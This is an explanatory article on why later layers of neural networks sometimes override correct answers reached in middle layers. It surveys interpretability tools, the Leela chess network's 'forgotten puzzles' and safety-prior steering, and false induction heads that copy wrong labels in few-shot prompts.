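# Why later layers of a neural network sometimes override correct answers found by earlier layers

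## What does it mean for a middle layer to hold an answer?

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer changes the numbers produced by the previous one, and normally only the last layer's result counts as the network's answer. Researchers can also work out what the network would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Usually the guess gets better from layer to layer, but sometimes it is correct at a middle layer and wrong at the last one, which is called an override. Researchers have reported overrides in image classifiers, chess networks, language models and vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. For language models, most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, since outsiders can only look inside a network whose internal numbers are public.

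A middle layer contains a long list of numbers, not a sentence or a chess move. Researchers need a tool to find an answer in those numbers, and what they can claim about the answer depends on the tool they use.

### The running sum

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers: 1,600 of them in the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and 2,560 in Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google with 34. The vector starts out as a code for the token itself. Each layer then computes two updates and adds them on. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. The vector after layer l is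 therefore the sum of everything so far:

h_l = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_l + MLP_l)

This running vector is called the residual stream. Some chess networks work the same way, with one vector for each square of the board. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that information added by one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. They also saw hints that some components delete information by reading it and adding its negative. Later layers can therefore override a correct answer either by erasing it or by leaving it in place and adding more weight to something else.

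To get from the last vector to an answer, the model normalises the vector (brings it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, 50,257 of them in GPT-2. The softmax function turns these logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

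where V is the size of the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing here, so only the differences count. The most useful difference for present purposes is the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival. While the margin is positive, the correct answer leads.

Because the last vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) splits each logit into one term for the starting vector, one for every attention part and one for every MLP. Each part of each layer raises or lowers the margin, and the network's answer depends on the margin after the last part.

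### A small example

Suppose a network has 24 layers and chooses between two answers. After layer 20, the correct answer has a logit of 12 and the wrong one has a logit of 10, so the margin is 2. With two candidates, the softmax reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin)), which gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88. Layers 21 to 24 then reduce the margin by 3, to −1. The correct answer's probability falls to 0.27, and the network gives the wrong answer.

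| | Correct answer | Rival | Margin | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 20 | 12 | 10 | +2 | 0.88 |
| At the output, if late layers lower the correct answer | 9 | 10 | −1 | 0.27 |
| At the output, if late layers raise the rival | 12 | 13 | −1 | 0.27 |

The two endings in the table can't be told apart from the model's output, even though the late layers reduced support for the correct answer in one and left it unchanged in the other. The minus 3 is also only a total, and an explanation of an override has to identify which parts of the late layers produced it. Four layers might each have contributed a little, or the late attention parts might have added minus 4 and the MLPs plus 1.

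The arithmetic leaves out normalisation, which divides the whole vector by a measure of its size, and that size changes with depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats normalisation as approximately a single factor that scales all contributions alike. Such a factor can shrink or widen one candidate's lead over another but cannot reverse it, so the probabilities at a middle layer are less reliable than the order of the candidates.

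### Tools that decode a layer

The simplest tool is the logit lens. It takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the network's own output step to it, as though that layer were the last. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write it as

logits at layer l = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l)

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm the normalisation. For the final layer this is just the model's ordinary output. For any other layer it is what the output would be if all the remaining layers added nothing, so "what the network would answer if it stopped here" is a literal description. The lens needs no training, and no helper model could have smuggled the answer in. It does assume that middle layers already store information in the format which the output step expects, and in some models they don't, in which case the lens returns nonsense or simply repeats the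 input.

The tuned lens is meant to fix that problem. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) train a small correction for each layer, a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l, and apply the logit lens to A_l · h_l + b_l instead of to h_l. They fit the correction so that the decoded prediction is as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The training doesn't use the true answer, so the correction is unlikely to learn facts that the model lacks. But the target is the final prediction even when that prediction is wrong, and Barez and colleagues warn that the correction may make middle layers look more like the output than they are. A tuned lens should therefore tend to hide disagreements between the middle layers and the output, so a disagreement that still appears under it deserves somewhat more trust.

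A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network. Researchers run the network on many labelled examples, record the vectors at one layer, and train the probe to predict some property from them, such as a word's part of speech or the right answer to a question. Unlike the logit lens, a probe can find information in a form that the network's output step would never pick up. But a probe learns from the correct labels, so it may be working out part of the answer itself. A standard check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its success is weak evidence about the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other weaknesses of the method. Even a probe that passes this check and gets the right answer from layer 20 shows only that the answer can be computed from layer 20. The network itself may never compute it from there,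 because a vector can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

### Tools that change a layer

Lenses and probes only read a network's internal values, so they cannot show what causes its output. Activation patching can, because it changes those values. The researcher overwrites some of the values in one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observes how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which produces "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which produces "Rome". The researcher saves the vectors from the Eiffel Tower run, runs the Colosseum prompt as a baseline, and then runs it again after replacing the vector at a single layer and token with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris",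 that vector was enough to bring about the answer in the new context. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. To study an override, a researcher could copy late-layer values from a run that keeps the correct answer into a run that loses it, and look for the copy that makes the margin positive again.

Patching cannot as easily find causes that work together. Suppose two late components both promote the wrong answer, and either is enough to produce it. Patching only one of them changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither is responsible. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves, for several idealised kinds of connection, that patching a single site at a time cannot detect certain interactions between sites.

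Ablation removes a component to see what the network does without it. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, also lists replacing the output with its average, with random values or with values from another input. If removing a late component makes the correct answer win, the network needed that component for the override. The logit lens is an extreme ablation, since it zeroes every layer after the one being examined. Zeroing those layers can remove more than their effect on the particular answer because, as Belrose and colleagues note, a network may come to rely on their average contribution as a fixed background.

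Ablation can also disagree with the running sum. In the example with 24 layers, suppose the late attention parts contributed minus 4 and the late MLPs plus 1. According to the sum, the margin would end at plus 3 without the late attention parts. But the late MLPs take the output of those attention parts as input, so removing it may change their contribution too. The sum gives each component's direct contribution, while ablation also includes its effects on later components. A component may have mattered even if ablating it has no effect, because other components can carry the same information.

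### Readable and leading answers

Papers on this subject often report that a layer "knows" or "contains" the correct answer, which can mean two different things. An answer is readable at a layer if a specified tool can decode it there, even if it ranks fifth or twentieth. It is leading if it ranks first, so that the network would give that answer if it stopped at that layer. Later layers can override only a leading answer. If the correct answer ranks twentieth at layer 20 and a wrong answer wins at the output, the later layers failed to promote the correct one. This failure is much less surprising than an override, and it doesn't suggest that the network would have done better with fewer layers.

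In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) describe an example of a word that is readable many layers before it ranks first. They gave Gemma-3-4B the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin" at a probability of 92%. To answer, the model first has to get from Dallas to Texas. They decoded its vectors with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). This lens shows which words a vector makes the model more likely to write now or later, not only its guess for the next token. At the token "Dallas", the word "Texas" ranks high from layer 6 on, but the top word is still "Dallas", and "Texas" reaches first place only at layer 28.

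Zahedi and colleagues then tested whether the model uses "Texas" to reach its answer. At layer 21, they replaced the "Texas" part of that vector with "California", and the model answered "Sacramento" with 89% probability. So the model was relying on a word that was not ranked first. "Texas" can also be decoded around layer 25 at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. But when they edited the state or country at that position across many similar questions, they found that the model does not use it there. Decoding a word from a layer therefore doesn't show whether the model uses it.

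Whether an answer is "leading" also depends on which candidates it is compared with. Over the whole vocabulary, the top token at a middle layer may be a comma, so researchers who use classification tasks tend to compare only the available labels. Halawi and colleagues also correct for a model's standing preference for one label. In a task with two classes, they count the model as correct if the probability of the right label is above that label's own median over the dataset. This makes the results steadier, but an answer can then count as correct even when the other label has the higher logit, so a curve of accuracy over layers in such a study doesn't exactly measure how often the right answer leads.

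### Where the idea came from

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, were the first to describe the effect as "overthinking" inside a network. They worked with convolutional image classifiers, an older design than the transformer, and attached six small classifiers to each at points between 15% and 90% of the way through its computation. In one version of the experiment, they trained only these additions and left the original network unchanged, so that they could watch how its prediction developed. They say a network overthinks an image whenever one of the internal classifiers is already right. Usually the final answer is right too, and the remaining layers only waste computation. When the final answer is wrong, the later layers have overridden a correct prediction, which the paper calls the destructive effect. This accounted for up to about half of a network's errors.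 That figure is generous, because only one of the six internal predictions has to be right, and because the internal classifiers are in effect probes and share the weakness of probes.

In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. Applied to GPT-2, it showed guesses that were often nonsense in the first layers, then words of roughly the right kind, then better candidates. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model guessed "oreceptor" before reaching the correct "oregressive". In a text that repeated a phrase about plasma, the right word appeared only in the very last layers, so a network that stopped early would have missed it. Nostalgebraist cautioned that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

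That post mostly compared the middle layers' guesses with the model's own final guess. This comparison makes an override very hard to see, because a correct answer that later layers replace looks like an early mistake that the network fixed. Halawi and colleagues instead scored the middle layers against the true labels and found cases in which they were more accurate than the final layer. They borrowed the term "overthinking" from Kaya and colleagues.

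"Overthinking" now also has another meaning in research on models that write out their reasoning. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use "harmful overthinking" for cases where a model reaches the right answer in its text and then abandons it. Layer overthinking happens while a model computes a single output, such as one token or one chess move, and leaves no written trace.

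## Why does a chess network find the winning move and then play another?

Overrides are easier to study in chess than in language, because an engine can check which move wins. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, decoded the moves that the middle layers of a strong chess network would play. In some puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the output. The first version of the paper mentioned this only briefly, but most of the revised and retitled version is about it. Sandmann and colleagues argue that the network finds a winning attack, and that its last layers then replace it with something safer because safe moves were usually right in training.

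### A network that imitates a search

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It is a transformer with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its input describes the current position and the seven before it, and it keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. After the last layer, the policy head gives every legal move a probability. It computes each move's logit (the score that is converted into a probability) from only the vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands. The value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

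As a full engine, Leela combines this network with a search that tries out moves and replies. Sandmann and colleagues mainly studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. The search still matters, because the policy head learned to imitate it. For each training position, the search builds a tree of possible continuations. At every point in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

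Q + c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability that the policy head gives the move, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_total is the total number of visits to all moves. Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through the move, and c sets how much the search favours rarely visited moves. A move with a small P gets few visits at first, but if the positions after it are evaluated well, Q rises and the search returns to it. The policy head is then trained to predict each move's share of the visits, so the network learns to approximate in one pass what the search would produce after hundreds of visits.

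### Reading a move from a middle layer

The ordinary logit lens doesn't work on Leela, because of where the network normalises its vectors. Most language models normalise only a copy of the residual stream, on its way into each attention part or MLP, and leave the running sum itself alone until the end. Leela normalises the sum itself, twice in every layer:

h′ = LayerNorm(α · h + attention(h))

h″ = LayerNorm(α · h′ + MLP(h′))

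where α is a fixed factor of about 2.34. Each normalisation also multiplies the numbers in the vector by learned scales. The paper numbers the layers from 0 to 14, so a vector taken after layer 8 still has twelve normalisations ahead of it, and the policy head expects vectors that have been through all of them.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the rest of the network with every later attention part and MLP set to zero, but keep the normalisations and their scales. They drop the constants that the later normalisations would add. This is a judgement call, but keeping the constants changes the share of solved puzzles by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They avoid the tuned lens because it tends to hide the disagreements they are looking for.

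They then held a tournament in which each layer always played its top move and every pair of layers played 400 games. The results are in Elo, the usual chess rating, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Move taken from | Elo |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
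| Output (after layer 14) | 2,268 |

Layers 6 to 11 together add little more than 100 points, and the last layer alone adds about 600. The first version of the paper had similar ratings, 1,731 for layer 13 and 2,264 for the output. Ratings against other bots on the chess site Lichess also climb steeply over the last three layers. Leela would therefore be a much weaker player without its last layer, even if that layer does some things wrong in some positions.

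Leela's ranking of the legal moves also changes late. Up to about layer 12, it has little in common with the final ranking. In GPT-2, by contrast, the agreement between middle layers and the output grows almost steadily with depth. It is therefore normal for Leela's top move to change late, and most of these changes must be improvements, or the ratings would not rise.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move has the highest probability at some middle layer but not at the output. They started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those in which a weaker Leela network gave the correct move a probability below 5%, so that the answer was not obvious, and in which the opponent's reply was close to forced. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves in the solution a probability above 50% once the earlier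 moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they used similar criteria to select 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

Those two numbers come from heavily filtered puzzles, so they don't show how often Leela overrides a correct move. A separate set of 10,000 puzzles of mixed difficulty is a better guide. Leela solves 88.6% of them. The paper's figures imply that in about 450 of the rest, an earlier layer finds the right move and a later one overrides it, while no layer solves the other 700 or so. Overrides would then account for roughly two in five of the network's failures on that set.

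In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player at some point has less material than at the start. In 98.3%, the first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The network instead plays a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Its move is rarely another way to win, since on average the output gives only 0.7% of its probability to other winning moves. It gives 28.3% to moves that lead to a roughly equal position and 27.0% to moves that clearly lose.

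The value head, applied to the positions one move later, favours the position after the correct move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This doesn't show that one part of the network solves the puzzle better than another, because the value head is evaluating positions in which the move has already been made. On average, it estimates the player's chance of winning at 21.6% in the puzzle position and 75.6% after the correct move. The network can therefore usually identify the position as winning once the correct move has been made, which is easier than finding the move.

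The "forgotten" puzzles also differ in when the correct move loses the lead. In 43.7% of them, it still ranks first after layer 13, and only the last layer displaces it. In the rest, it loses first place earlier, and some of those early leads may have been luck.

### A mate in two

In the paper's main example, the player is badly behind but can force mate in two, starting with a queen sacrifice that captures on f1 with check. The table shows the probability of that move at several depths in the network, alongside the probability of the most probable alternative at each depth. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

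| Move taken from | Queen takes f1 | Strongest rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | +0.7 |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | +0.4 |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | +0.8 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | +3.3 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 12.5% | +0.9 |
| Output | 5.8% | 37.0% | −1.9 |

In Leela's final output, the most probable move is a queen retreat to c8, which had a probability of 0.07% after layer 12. Another queen retreat comes second and a rook move third. According to Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, every move other than the sacrifice leaves the player the equivalent of more than four pawns behind. Leela's value head gives the player a 96.0% chance of losing before the sacrifice and a 99.8% chance of winning after it.

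After layer 0, four queen captures share 98% of the probability, and the winning sacrifice is the most probable of them. This looks like a rule of thumb in favour of captures that happens to be right here, and is hardly evidence that the network has found a mate. The later changes are more interesting, because the sacrifice's probability jumps to 88.3% at layer 12, and then its margin falls by 2.4 at layer 13 and by another 2.8 at the last layer.

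Other forgotten puzzles go differently. In one, a winning rook sacrifice reaches 88.0% at layer 10 but ends at 12.1%, behind two rook moves that lead to an almost equal position, so the network gives up a win but doesn't blunder. In another, a queen sacrifice gets 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%. In a third, the network plays a plain capture on a7 instead of a back-rank mate, so the replacement is not always a quiet move.

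### Had the network looked ahead?

A winning move could be the top choice at layer 12 because the network has used information about later moves, or because the move resembles others that often win. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether the same network uses such information, with about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker Leela network does not. Each solution has at least three moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. If the network looks ahead, information about the follow-up should influence its choice of the first move.

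One test used activation patching. Researchers altered a detail of the position, for example by adding a pawn, so that Leela's output changed a lot but a weaker network's output hardly changed. They then copied vectors from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, copying the vector for the square where the follow-up move lands reduced the log-odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

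Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which the information travels. The attention part of each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that set how much information every square receives from every other square. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the follow-up to the landing square of the first move, where the policy head can use it. When they set the single entry for that pair of squares to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. They also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up lands, and it was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

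The tests above used puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated them on forgotten puzzles and found much the same pattern. By their criterion, information about the follow-up affects the correct move in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles that suited the patching test. The probe predicts the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In the mate in two, zeroing the single attention entry cuts the final probability of the queen sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%. So even after the override, part of the move's remaining probability comes from look-ahead.

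These results show that the information is present and has some effect, but not that it put the correct move in the lead. A further test covers 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead is present and the correct move still leads after layer 13. Cutting the one entry removes the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when the head's strongest other entry is cut. A head in layer 13, one of several that Cruz (2025) had linked to look-ahead, can partly replace the one in layer 12. Cutting the matching entry in both heads raises the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum figures because the information may also take other routes, but for more than half of these puzzles nobody has shown that the correct move's lead depends on look-ahead.

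Researchers also disagree about whether any of this counts as search or calculation. Jenner and colleagues make a limited claim, because they tested for look-ahead along one line of play and not for the comparison of several lines that search normally involves. Sceptics think pattern recognition can explain even this look-ahead. A network that has seen many games can learn patterns that span several moves. To recognise such a pattern, it has to check the square where a rook will land two moves later, so it would pass all three tests without calculating anything.

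The sceptics add that a player who has seen a forced mate is sure of winning, so a network that had calculated one should estimate a high chance of winning. Leela often doesn't. Even on solved puzzles, the value head's estimate averages only 63.0% before the winning move and 88.6% after it. Sandmann and colleagues reply that the value head learned to predict how games end under Leela's own style of play, so a low estimate is correct when the policy head gives the winning move a low probability. To check this, they averaged the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by each move's probability. For forgotten puzzles the average is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%.

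That answers the objection about confidence, but it isn't positive evidence that the network calculates. The network may instead be recognising multi-move patterns. Even if it only recognised a winning pattern at layer 12, it still discarded a correct answer when it played something else. But the paper's statement that the model "computes the correct tactical solution" would then be too strong.

### The training target favours the right move

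The policy head is trained to imitate a search, and that search almost always finds the sacrifice in the positions where the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the search itself misses the sacrifice by running it, with its original training settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and the correct move got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. These positions most likely never came up in training, because the network would have learned to play the sacrifice if they had.

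The same experiment measured how closely each layer matches the target, using cross-entropy, the quantity that training minimizes. On forgotten puzzles, cross-entropy rises from 1.72 at layer 13 to 2.22 at the output, so the last layer makes the match worse. On solved puzzles, it falls from 1.03 to 0.52. Layer 13 is closer to the target than the output in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles but in only 7.3% of solved ones. This rules out a badly chosen target as the explanation. The results are consistent with a last layer that learned something useful for ordinary positions and applies it in a few where it does harm.

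In real play, the engine's search can correct this error. Sandmann and colleagues varied how many positions the full engine could examine and compared the normal policy with one taken from layer 13. When limited to one position, the engine just plays the policy's top move.

| Puzzles solved | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, normal policy | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
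| Forgotten, layer 13 policy | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved, normal policy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved, layer 13 policy | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

The zero and the 100% in the first column follow from how the puzzles were chosen. Searching eight positions is enough to recover more than half of the forgotten moves. The search succeeds because the value head correctly rates the position after the sacrifice, so a few visits raise the move's Q and lead the search to visit it more. The override therefore mostly means some extra searching for the complete engine, while a network without search plays the wrong move.

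### A learned preference for safety

If the network wasn't trained to choose quiet moves, something else must explain them, and the paper proposes a safety prior. A prior is a learned tendency to favour what was usual in training, whatever the current input shows. Giving up the queen is a bad idea in most chess positions, so a network that avoids such moves will usually be right.

To look for this prior, Sandmann and colleagues needed a measure of safe play. They took one from Stockfish 8, a version from 2016 that still judged positions with formulas written by people. These formulas score separate concepts such as the safety of each king and the threats that each side is making. For a layer ℓ and a concept c, the paper defines the layer's concept preference as

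Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · [c(position after m) − c(position now)]

where the sum runs over all legal moves m, and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives to a move. Suppose a layer gives 70% to a move that improves the safety of the player's king by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and 30% to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

In an analysis of 10,000 positions from games between computer programs, early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 on, that tendency weakens, and the layers give more weight to protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

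This fits the theory, but it is only a correlation. Playing strength doubles over the same layers, and better players also protect their king, so the shift towards safety could be part of playing well and unrelated to the sacrifices the network abandons.

### Steering the network towards attack

For a causal test, the paper uses steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the network runs. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which small change to the layer's vectors would most increase the concept preference at the output. They averaged this over ordinary positions to get a direction v, and then changed the vector of every square to

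h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v

In this formula, α is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes the network away from the concept. They tried twelve strengths at each layer, using one half of the 10,000 mixed puzzles to choose the strength and the other half to measure the result, so that a lucky setting would not inflate it.

Steering worked best after layer 13, when it reduced the weight the network gave to reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. At one fixed strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but no longer solved 129 others. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large forgotten set without further adjustment. For all four safety-related concepts, the improvement came from steering towards riskier play, and steering in random directions had far less effect.

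Steering the network much earlier, at layer 2, to favour attacks on the opponent's king also works, raising the share of solved puzzles to 92.1%. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovers, the correct move's probability stays close to its usual course through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain appears only in the last layer. The early steering therefore does little to help the network find the move, and works mainly by making the last layer less likely to reject it.

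### How much does steering explain?

The main difficulty is that chess puzzles reward aggression. Nearly every solution in the forgotten set starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so anything that makes the network more aggressive should raise its score, whether or not a safety prior caused the failures. The paper's own figures show this happening. In the mixed set, the steering that recovers 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles also solves 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no correct leading answer to restore. These previously unsolved puzzles make up about 240 of the 519 gains.

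The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is some evidence, but weaker than it seems. A move that led at a middle layer probably has more support left at the output than one that never led, so a smaller push is enough to bring it back to the top.

Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection. They measured how well each of 31 concepts separates captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from other moves in the same position. Steering tends to work better with concepts that separate these moves well, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles at layer 13. However, steering with three of the four safety concepts works clearly better than this relation predicts, and the opponent's threats exceed the prediction by the most. So the effect isn't just a general push towards forcing moves. The fourth concept, the safety of the player's own king, does about as well as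 predicted and helps only in the last layers.

The prior also can't be a fixed penalty on sacrifices, because the late layers often promote them. In one solved puzzle, the probability of the winning bishop sacrifice is 23% after layer 11, 51% after layer 12, 67% after layer 13 and 93% at the output. The paper doesn't explain why the last layer strengthens this sacrifice but suppresses the queen sacrifice on f1. It identifies the last layer's MLP as the component that reshapes the policy most, but how that MLP or any other part of the network represents "safety" is unknown. Stockfish's formulas are a human-designed substitute for whatever the network uses, and they evaluate a position only one move ahead.

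The steering results are good evidence that the balance between caution and attack affects which move ranks highest after the last layer. They are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that safety priors are a primary cause of forgotten puzzles. A more telling experiment would be to find the parts of the last layer that make the sacrifice less likely to be played, remove only those, and check that the puzzles no layer had solved stay unsolved.

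Sandmann and colleagues also found forgetting when they applied their lens to four more Leela networks, which had vectors of 256 to 768 numbers and either 10 or 15 layers. In each network, some puzzles that an earlier layer had solved were unsolved at the output. The researchers ran the look-ahead and steering experiments only on the original network. All Leela networks also normalise the residual stream itself, which few language models do, so it's unclear from the chess results alone whether late overrides of this kind come from chess, from this design, or from something other networks share.

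## When does the prompt pull a model away from a correct answer?

The chess network chose its move from the position alone, but a language model's prompt can also contain a wrong answer, for example in a mislabelled example, a user's opinion or one of the options in a multiple-choice question. This makes errors easier to trace, because researchers can run the model with and without the misleading part and compare the two runs layer by layer. The comparison doesn't always show an override, because a misleading prompt can also keep the right answer from ranking first at any layer.

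### False examples

Much of this research goes back to the 2023 experiments of Halawi and colleagues on few-shot classification, where the prompt lists solved examples, called demonstrations, and ends with a new case for the model to label. A prompt might contain forty film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", and then an unlabeled review.

In the main version of the experiment, called the permuted-label setting, each class in the demonstrations always carried the same wrong label. With the classes plant, sport and animal, for instance, all plants might carry the label "sport", all sports "animal" and all animals "plant". Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt tried this on 14 datasets covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, logical relations between sentences, and topics. They tested eleven open models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, using up to 40 demonstrations per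 prompt.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were permuted than when they were correct. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points, and a mixture of half correct and half permuted labels lowered it by 12. On datasets with more than two classes, the model chose the specific wrong label that the demonstrations suggested about twice as often as it did at the start.

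Under the logit lens, accuracy in the first layers is about the same with correct and with false demonstrations. After that, it keeps rising with correct demonstrations and falls with false ones. The critical layer is where the gap between the two accuracies first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, it lies between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. With false demonstrations, GPT-J is more accurate after 16 layers than at the output on all but one dataset, and Llama-2-7B is more accurate after 19 layers than at the output on all 14 datasets.

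Halawi and colleagues then removed different parts of the late layers to see which ones reduce accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the 14 datasets.

| Model and labels | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT2-XL, permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
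| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |

"Late" means after layer 16 in GPT-J, after layer 30 in GPT2-XL and after layer 32 in GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads helps as much as removing the entire late layers, while removing only the late MLPs has almost no effect. The other two models gain little. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the changes in GPT-NeoX could be noise.

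GPT-J's gain of 10.3 points means that on at least one prompt in ten, the late layers overrode an answer that was right after layer 16, at least by the study's adjusted measure of accuracy. But more than half of the harm from permuted labels is already present at layer 16. The full model does 28.1 points worse with permuted labels than with correct ones, and without the late layers it still does 16.3 points worse.

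### Heads that copy the wrong label

Late attention heads might be responsible because a head can copy a label from a similar example only once the model has worked out which examples are similar, and this happens gradually across the layers. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for what they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier place where the current word occurred and promotes the word that came next. A false induction head does the same with classes instead of words. If the new case is a vegetable, it attends to the labels that followed earlier vegetables and makes the model more likely to repeat them.

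To find such heads, they calculated a prefix-matching score for every head:

PM = (sum of a_i over examples of the same class) − (sum of a_i over all other examples) / (C − 1)

Here a_i is the share of the head's attention on the label of example i while the model processes the new case, and C is the number of possible labels. Suppose the new case is "beet" and there are three classes. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", 0.1 on the labels after sports and 0.1 on the labels after animals, its score is 0.6 − 0.2 / 2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the three classes scores 0.

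The scores are low in early layers and rise around the critical layer. In GPT-J, zeroing the output of the five heads with the highest scores, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels, averaged over the 14 datasets, with little loss of accuracy on correct demonstrations. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. The selection used only a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals, so the same heads evidently have similar effects in many tasks. On the toy dataset, the five heads also raised the logit of the false label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, on average, while random heads raised neither more than the other.

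Zeroing these heads leaves most of the gap, and it helps less when some of the prompt's labels are correct. With half of the labels correct, zeroing them closed 15.1% of the gap on average, and the gap grew on one dataset of sentence pairs. Zeroing heads can also disturb a network in ways unrelated to copying.

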